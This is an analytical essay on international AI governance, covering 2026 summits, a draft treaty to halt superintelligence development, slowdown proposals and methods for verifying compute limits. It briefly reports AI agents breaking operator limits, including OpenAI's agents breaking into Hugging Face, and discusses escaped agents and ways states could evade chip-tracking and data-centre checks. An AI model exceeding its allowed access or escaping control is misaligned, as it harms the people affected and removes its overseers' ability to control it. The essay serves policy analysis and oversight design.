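The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not initially sign the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in Macron's meeting, but none of their countries was among the first six signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

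More governments support a separate call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, closed a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. They called on UN members to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists its six proposed elements: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to put the rest into practice.

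The last element matters most to the countries that form the UN's majority. Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's envoy for technology, pointed out that high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. A government without such a team might be unable to act on a warning about an escaped AI agent. Guterres wants a fund to build this capacity, with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the closing statement names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

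Guterres hopes for a framework within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December. Gill says it would give each country a structure for building its own safety arrangements, and would not be a treaty or a regulation. He told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that its purpose is to make national approaches compatible "without imposing a single model". This modest aim makes it easier for governments to join, but those that join would not have to change much. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

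### Why Washington opposes new bodies

A White House official said on 1 September that the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to a Reuters story cited in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). The series of meetings on the subject was to end with the leaders' summit in Miami, so other governments had three months to argue against the US position.

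At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that regulation could paralyse AI, and the United States declined to sign the joint statement. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority, and has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*).

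A supporter of this position could add that most members of an international body would have no frontier AI companies, so they could vote for rules whose burden fell almost entirely on American and Chinese firms. The body would also be hard to abolish, even if its rules were out of date.

This is a decent argument against an international regulator but a weak one against sharing tests and accident reports, and the administration seems to recognize the difference. The United States belongs to a network of national testing institutes that finished its first guidance on best practice in July, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In October, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent breaks its operator's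 limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Britain or the UN could adopt that definition immediately without creating a new institution. The United States is therefore more likely to accept AISI's standards than an international inspectorate, provided that national institutes do the checking.

### Why Beijing prefers the United Nations

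China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported discussions within the UN on setting up an international institution for AI, asserted that all countries have an equal right to develop the technology, and opposed "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back. From Beijing's point of view this complaint is fair, because the network of testing institutes includes the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya but not China, and Washington restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

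Beijing also has less principled reasons for working through the UN. Most UN members are developing countries that want cheap access to AI, which Chinese open-weight models give them. Talks among more than 190 states are also unlikely to limit Chinese developers soon. When the Bridgetown summit opened, the UN's talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons had just been extended again, to 2028. China doesn't rely on the UN alone. In July 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

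Guterres gives a different reason for a central UN role, which is that no other body represents everyone. He said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in a discussion of AI. This broad membership gives the UN a strong claim to speak for the people AI will affect. It helps less in deciding how to test a model, which is a job for a few hundred specialists who mostly work in a handful of countries.

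### What leverage do the others have?

Countries without frontier AI developers can still refuse to let foreign ones sell to them. On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for a law that would require every frontier AI company operating there to keep its systems secure, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, or face "significant penalties". It has not published a draft law, threshold or starting date. Macron would also make acceptance of the Paris Call's principles a condition of market access, and Mottley wants the right to switch off a product she has bought.

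Few countries have a large enough market to regulate AI developers alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that complying with Australia's rules costs a developer $200 million a year and its Australian sales bring in $100 million. The developer would do better to leave. If ten countries with markets of that size adopted the same rules, one set of tests and reports would satisfy all of them, and leaving would cost the developer $1 billion a year in sales. If each country wrote different rules, the developer's costs would rise along with the sales at stake, and it might still leave. Common standards would therefore be worth having even if the US government ignored them.

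Market access has two weaknesses, though. Australia can require security during a model's development, as it intends to, but it can't see inside a data centre in Texas, where recursive self-improvement would happen before anything went on sale. It also has little leverage over a developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing in the country. So the pressure would fall mainly on American companies, and the US government could retaliate with tariffs.

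The chip supply chain looks like a much stronger source of leverage. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could slow every frontier developer by withholding their exports. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and Dutch chipmaking machines contain American parts, which gives the United States a say in where they are sold. The United States has used this leverage against China with its allies' help, and those allies seem very unlikely to use it against the United States.

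Britain's main asset is its ability to test models. AISI examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and the model got through the institute's most advanced cyber test in a little over five hours (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*). AISI had expected to use that test for months. Its American counterpart has about an eighth of its budget, so American officials have a practical reason to read what the British find. But AISI can't compel any company to share a model and relies on the laboratories' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so it has to be careful about publishing results that would embarrass them. It can download open-weight models without a company's cooperation, which makes most of the leading Chinese models easier for it to examine than the American ones.

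Finally, these countries can bring people together. Macron got the US treasury secretary and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to join the same meeting, and the UN expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts in Barbados. Such meetings are useful if somebody has a text ready for the participants to debate, but attending requires almost nothing of them.

### Could the two leading powers join later?

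Smaller countries have started agreements that great powers later joined. Ireland began pressing the UN for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one ten years later, and China joined in 1992. In a milder example, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries and do not include China, wrote principles for AI in 2019. The G20, which includes China, drew its own principles from them the same year. Turobov (2025) notes in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* that the G20 principles are non-binding.

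Canada led the campaign for the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states have joined it, but the United States, Russia and China have not. They seem to have accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let them keep their nuclear weapons while barring other members from acquiring them, whereas the mine ban would have taken away a weapon they still wanted. On this evidence, Washington and Beijing might later adopt other countries' definitions, tests and reporting rules for AI, which would restrict them little. They are much less likely to accept limits on AI development written by others.

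The G20 can't force its members to join a compact. In 2025 it adopted a declaration over American objections, and the White House accused South Africa, the host, of having "weaponised" its presidency. Burnham could also get a compact adopted in Manchester without American support, but it would miss much of its purpose if it left out the United States, which has the best models.

Critics of these efforts can therefore say that rules without America and China bind nobody who matters. That is true of any limit on training, because countries such as Norway and Barbados aren't training the models that would be limited. It is less true of the Paris Call, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed it although the American government didn't. These companies build the models, so their promises have some value even without a treaty. But if they keep those promises while Google, Meta and xAI make none, they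 may lose ground to competitors that spend less on safety. None of the first ten companies to sign was Chinese, so for now the Paris Call places more demands on American developers than on their Chinese rivals, which won't increase support for it in Washington.

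## What would an agreement to limit or halt development require?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan that would stop companies from building more capable models. None of the plans from Britain, France or the United Nations would do so. Its fifteen draft treaty articles would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, perhaps for decades. Scher and his three colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft calls catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. Many experts put the danger much lower, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

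### Two powers in charge

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. The council would appoint the head of a technical body, which would track chips and approve training runs day to day. Other states could join the agreement and suggest changes, and the council might later admit a few of them. But an amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed on it, so a new rule would bind India even if India opposed it.

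This draft would create a directorate of two powers, China and the United States. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that these two countries build most frontier AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. Xiao and colleagues deny that Chinese-American cooperation on AI would create such a directorate.

Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. The draft borrows a solution from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a member of that treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

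### Limits on training and chips

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Nobody can test a model for that ability before training it, so the draft limits compute instead. It treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

The unit for chips is Nvidia's H100. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. The times in the table assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed.

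| Threshold | What happens above it | Time to reach it with 16 H100s | Time with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | A training run needs approval and monitoring | 7 days | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of an existing model | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training at all, apart from exemptions | 2 years | Under 3 hours |

A developer training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show the technical body all its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so a French university training a model for a month on a modest cluster would need approval from both countries' inspectors. The technical body could stop the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

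The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025, took three times as much compute, and some laws use a threshold near 10²⁶ FLOP, about a hundred times higher. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. The technical body could also exempt work it considered safe, such as training for self-driving cars or medicine.

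To enforce these limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a monitored facility, though the owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The technical body would track new chips from the factory and approve every transfer. Countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips, which gives them a reason to join.

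The draft's more detailed timetable conflicts with the 120-day deadline. Inspectors would reach clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those of more than 1,000 by day 10 and those of 100 by day 100. They would not reach the smallest clusters until the second year. This schedule makes more sense than the deadline, because 1,000 chips would take about 12 days to reach the banned level and 100 chips would take 117. The largest clusters could still exceed the limit within hours, so governments would have to locate them before the agreement began.

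### How a fixed cap erodes

A cap on compute works only as long as developers don't learn to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years. A training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap would then produce a model that takes 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, which is close to the level those laws treat as the frontier.

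The council could compensate by lowering the cap, which would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP after four years to hold models at the capability it allows today. But 16 H100s, which would need two years to reach today's cap, could complete a run of that size in nine days. To keep the run at two years, the council would also have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster by a factor of 81, from 16 H100s to a fifth of one. By MIRI's comparison, that is about as powerful as a home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

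The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. Their range is about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, which compounds over four years to between about 11-fold and nearly 800-fold, so nobody can say with much confidence how long a given cap would last. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving. The rate may also have risen since 2023, because AI now helps write the software that trains new models.

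Scher and colleagues propose three ways to counter this erosion. They set the cap low to leave a margin. The technical body would test models trained below the cap to see whether they were improving, and its head could tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, but extending the change would require both powers to agree. Most importantly, the draft would ban research that makes training more efficient. If a ban slowed efficiency gains from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, training would become about 3 times as efficient over four years instead of 81 times.

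In November 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its models after pre-training, a measure of how badly they predict text, and proposed using it instead of compute to measure the pace of progress, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Developers couldn't get around a limit on perplexity by training more efficiently. But they could still improve a model through post-training, which probably uses more than half of the leading American laboratories' compute. They would also have to train a model to learn its perplexity, whereas they can calculate FLOP in advance.

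### Banning research

The draft would restrict research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on spreading a training run across many small sites. Research on a single application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The two powers would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

A ban on research into new training methods would mainly need to reach the few people who can test them, because an untested idea is of little use. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical. Most researchers want legal, well-paid work, so a government could slow the field considerably by stopping publication and funding. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. After the Cold War, an international centre kept Soviet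 nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they wouldn't help spread nuclear weapons.

American law might be an obstacle to a ban on publishing AI research. Since 1946 the United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question for far more people.

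Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could secretly develop a different kind of AI. A more immediate problem is that their proposed ban was designed for research done by people. In August 2025 the best models didn't seem able to advance AI research much, so the draft agreement lets people run existing models fairly freely. Scher and colleagues warned that this would have to change once models could do such work. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Automated coding makes it easier for a small group to test its ideas, though it isn't the same as inventing a training method. A halt that began now would probably have to control what existing models do as well as the training of new ones, which would require closer surveillance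 than the draft provides for.

### Enforcing the agreement and leaving it

Suppose American intelligence agencies find signs of a secret data centre in China, and Washington asks for an inspection at short notice. Under the draft, China must let inspectors in within 24 hours, but only once the council has approved the inspection by consensus, and China can veto that approval. It can also veto a formal finding that it broke the agreement. The United States would have the same vetoes if China accused an American company.

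Each power could still act alone, however. The draft allows any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence to take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, that member should first try sanctions and other peaceful means. The other members promise not to retaliate. These measures could work against a small country but would be very dangerous against China or the United States, because a nuclear power may retaliate despite its promise if its data centre is bombed. Enforcement between the two leading powers would therefore depend mainly on the threat of sabotage.

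Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice. During that time it would give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and the other members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms are meant to stop a country from building up its industry inside the agreement and then racing ahead outside it. There is a precedent in North Korea, which withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to test a bomb. But it is hard to imagine an American president dismantling most of the country's AI industry to exercise a legal right to withdraw. A great power that wanted to leave would more likely keep its chips and dare the others to act.

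The agreement has no end date. The draft suggests that governments could lift the restrictions once researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems in controlling AI and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Both powers would have to agree to lift the restrictions, so either could prolong the halt.

### Slowing down without a halt

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies made a much milder proposal in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They want these tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic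 endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). This committed them to little, since the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. But rivals would need such tools to trust a slowdown, and the tools take years to develop.

The companies' leaders also changed their tone that summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

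Amodei's 30 November sequel to *Pacing the Frontier* proposes five principles for American legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is the most concrete. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on future ones, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

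Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each new model with the help of the last one. If it had to wait 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, the cycle would lengthen to 210 days, or 1.75 times as long. If AI later shortened the work to 14 days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days, more than seven times as long. The rule would therefore slow development less today than it would once AI had sped up the work. More efficient training wouldn't weaken this effect, because the rule limits time rather than compute. But the rule wouldn't limit how much better each model could be than the last, and companies could reduce the delay by continuing to use the previous model during the wait.

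Anthropic has also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. One company's restraint therefore does little to slow the industry, which is a good argument for a law that covers every company.

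Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but not controlling the officials who could stop it. He also thinks rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competitors. His concern about officials applies even more to the MIRI draft, under which two governments would supervise everyone's AI. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That reply is fair if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the officials' power is the more immediate danger.

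In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) propose that the United States and China each adopt guardrails to keep their AI systems from causing a catastrophe, and that each check the other's compliance, probably by tracking the use of compute. The deal would not slow AI development. They argue that America can't keep China from building very powerful AI, because ten times as much compute yields much less than ten times the performance. They also think President Trump's preference for deals based on shared interests could make such an agreement easier. The deal would require less of both countries than Amodei's speed limit, but Brundage and Werner don't say what the guardrails would be. Tracking compute can show that someone trained a large model, but not whether the model would refuse to help a terrorist.

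### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would sign an agreement intending to break it. They expect the Communist Party to ensure that Chinese companies didn't comply, while American courts would enforce the agreement against American companies. They also argue that China would gain from any rule that slowed its rivals, because it is behind. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They add that inspectors can't tell peaceful AI from weapons, since the same model can write both legal briefs and fraudulent emails. They say that Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this last argument.

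An American company that hid a data centre would risk lawsuits, leaks to the press and congressional hearings, far more than a Chinese company would risk by hiding one on the Party's orders. The draft agreement would offer asylum to whistleblowers to reduce this difference, but a Chinese engineer would still need more courage to speak up than an American one.

The Versailles example supports Dodge and Hochberg's case less well. As they say themselves, other governments knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond. Better inspections wouldn't have helped, and a similar lack of will could undermine an AI agreement. The argument about briefs and emails applies to bans on particular uses of AI, but it matters less for a cap on training, since inspectors would only need to establish how much compute a run used.

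How much cheating matters also depends on its scale. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s might escape detection and could break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 12 days, but it would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. A cluster of 100,000 could reach 10²⁶ in 12 days, but it would use so much electricity that it would be hard to hide. Small violations would therefore gain China little at first. But if training became three times as efficient each year, after four years the hidden 1,000 chips could match the results of today's 10²⁶ run in about two weeks, so the agreement would also need the research ban to slow those gains.

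Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and access to cloud computing, while America advanced as fast as possible. They admit that smugglers and cloud customers already get around such controls. Their plan can tolerate some evasion because it only has to keep China behind, whereas a halt has to prevent every dangerous project. But their plan offers no protection if an American company loses control of its system.

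A different worry is that China would keep going while America slowed down alone. Leavy (2026) makes this complaint about Amodei's September essay in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. But Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, so ChinaTalk expects that American companies would probably lose only part of their lead if they used less compute or less AI in their research. If they only waited longer to release finished models, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the gap might even widen. That supports a modest slowdown without China, such as Amodei's waiting period, but not a long halt, since Scher and colleagues expect that China would catch up with a paused America in about six months.

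Qian doubts that better estimates of the gap would settle the matter, because many Americans mistake China's ambitions for achievements. "Get ahead first" could therefore become a permanent argument against slowing down.

### What a halt would cost

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would give up some benefits, and they try to limit the loss by allowing existing models and specialised systems in their draft agreement. But some of the most impressive results come from general-purpose models. In November Mowshowitz reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859. If the draft agreement had taken effect a year earlier, nobody could have trained a more capable general-purpose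 model in the meantime.

How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how likely advanced AI is to cause catastrophe, how much a halt would reduce that risk, and how many lives AI could save. For a rough estimate, suppose that advanced AI could prevent a third of the about 60 million deaths each year, and that building it now carries a 10% risk of killing all 8 billion people alive. Going ahead would then lose 800 million lives in expectation, and each year of delay would lose 20 million. A halt that removed the risk entirely would be worth up to 40 years of delay. That limit would fall to 20 years if the halt only halved the risk, or to four years if it removed a risk of 1%. These figures leave out future generations, and counting them would greatly strengthen the case for caution.

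People who agree that human life is precious can still disagree about a halt, because they may differ on the risk or on whether more time would reduce it. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Researchers would have to make progress on safety without access to more capable models, which may be the ones they most need to study.

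### What the two governments say

Neither government has said it wants to slow down. Vice-President Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity", as Dodge and Hochberg quote him. Bessent rejected a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause". China insists on "equal rights to develop and use AI", and its account of what Xi said in Shenzhen, where he called for human control, doesn't mention the speed of development.

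A credible Chinese offer might answer Bessent's objection but not Vance's, because Vance objected to the emphasis on safety itself. Dodge and Hochberg believe Beijing strongly favors AI arms control, though for bad reasons. If they are right, Washington could test China's sincerity by proposing terms that would be hard to break secretly.

Scher and colleagues agree that the political will for their draft agreement doesn't exist. MIRI replies that many policies have no support until a crisis or near miss suddenly creates it. That is true of some policies, but a crisis can also make rivals more suspicious of each other, and governments may not have time to develop ways to verify a halt once the crisis begins.

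The draft therefore includes a gradual path. The two powers would begin by promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. They would then set up secure channels and notify each other before major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel announced in September belongs to the second stage, but neither government has publicly made the first-stage promise about cyberattacks. Advance notice of training runs would be a useful next step, since it would not limit anyone's research. However, it would tell a rival when to expect a new model, and each government would need a way to detect runs the other had not reported.

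## How could each side check that the other complies?

Governments that agree to limit AI training need to know where the other side's chips are, how they are being used, and whether the other side has hidden sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible violations into four kinds: lying about a declared training run, honestly declaring a run that breaks the rules, doing secret work in a data centre known to inspectors, and building a hidden data centre. A state that means to cheat will choose whichever route is least likely to get it caught, so excellent checks on known data centres achieve little if hidden ones are easy to build.

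### Why large sites are easier to police

An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in ordinary training, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, one chip would need about 29,000 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. A thousand chips working together would take a month, and 16 would take five years. With less precise arithmetic the chips can run about 2.5 times as fast, which would cut the five years to two. The table combines these times with site descriptions based largely on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

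| Chips on one site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Power needed | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | About 0.02 MW | Nothing |
| 100 | 10 months | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 MW | Cooling towers too big for the building |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | About 130 MW | A very large building and power supply |

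Large data centres are easier to find than small ones, and there are fewer of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW.

But a forbidden run can also finish much faster at a large site. An inspector who visited every two weeks could catch a run on 1,000 chips halfway through, whereas 100,000 chips could start and finish the same run overnight, so inspectors would have to watch large sites constantly. The main difficulty with small sites is finding them.

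### Looking for hidden sites

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a data centre can be recognised by its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers that normally serve much larger buildings. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In a test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. The test was small and nobody was trying to hide the data centres, though intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows of.

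Electricity records could help identify data centres, which use about the same amount of power day and night, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern of use. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A cheating government could also order its power companies to falsify the records, or generate the power on site. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power even 100,000 chips in secret.

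A state could hide AI chips more easily on land than under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could put 100,000 chips under the sea, but only under demanding conditions. Repairs would be easier in a disused mine. Disguising a data centre as an ordinary factory would be simpler still, because its deliveries and staff wouldn't look unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 chips, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

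### Splitting a training run across many sites

A developer can avoid having a large site by spreading training across smaller ones. In an ordinary data centre, the chips constantly exchange results over very fast links. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then all the sites average their changes. They exchange so little data that a household internet connection is enough.

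In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated a developer who has two years and keeps every site within the computing power of 16 H100s, the most the draft agreement allows outside monitored facilities.

| Size of the run | Sites needed | Cost of hardware | Size of an efficient run in one data centre that gives an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
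| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

These results are simulated and assume that chips run about twice as fast as in the example above. But developers have trained a real model, Covenant-72B, in this way. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing rather than waiting for data, which suggests that slow connections are a minor obstacle, at least at that scale.

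Distributed training is a much bigger problem for a strict limit than for a loose one. Anyone with $1.6 million could break the 10²⁴ limit with two sites that each look like a small office. Reaching 10²⁶ would require somebody to buy, install and repair about 75,000 chips at thousands of addresses. A single data centre could produce an equivalent model with about a fifth of the computing. Rahman recommends tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and protecting whistleblowers. Governments should also require owners to register any cluster with a lot of memory, since a site with little memory can hold only a small model.

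### Following the chips

A registry that follows each new chip from the factory, as in the draft agreement, should work well because the supply chain is narrow. Only three firms produce the fast memory that these chips need, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that governments could stop production if tracking failed. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too, since Huawei designs its own chips.

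Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace much of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a million chips could supply a thousand hidden sites, each able to break the 10²⁴ limit in a month.

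Owners could also move registered chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess ways to catch this. They write about American export controls but think the same methods could serve an international agreement. They rate shipping documents as the least effective method, because owners can forge them. A better method would be to ask the owner of a randomly chosen chip to deliver it to an American embassy or a similar office within a day or two, which would expose a chip that had left the country. This would work less well between the United States and China, because a government that kept chips at a secret site on its own territory could fetch the right one in time.

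A chip can also help prove its location. Advanced chips contain a secret key that identifies them. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply, which the chip signs with its key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds or less shows that the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. That would reveal that somebody had smuggled a chip from Singapore to Shanghai, but not that they had moved it across a city.

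Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to cheat. An owner could delay the replies to obscure the location, or use unusually fast private lines to make a distant chip seem close. Anyone who took over the servers could falsify the times. The method also doesn't work on a chip that is switched off or disconnected, though inspectors could visit the owner of a registered chip that stopped responding. Nvidia is developing such a system, but China would be unlikely to trust it because Nvidia runs the servers.

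### Inside a known data centre

The simplest way to check a data centre is to visit it, and inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Suppose a site has registered 100,000 chips and secretly removed 1,000. If inspectors ask to see 300 chosen at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one is missing.

They also need to make sure the chips are real. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald discuss, American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro helped smuggle servers to China and put non-working copies in their place, with matching serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Switching the equipment on would probably have exposed the copies.

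Inspecting only the sites a state declares can also give false confidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did this in Iraq in the 1980s and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. It now considers everything it knows about a country's nuclear activities.

Confirming that chips are genuine and in the right place doesn't show what they are computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would monitor every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would turn each piece of data into a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. The inspector would get only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later the inspector would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility,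 where computers would repeat the work to check whether the declared model had produced those results. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

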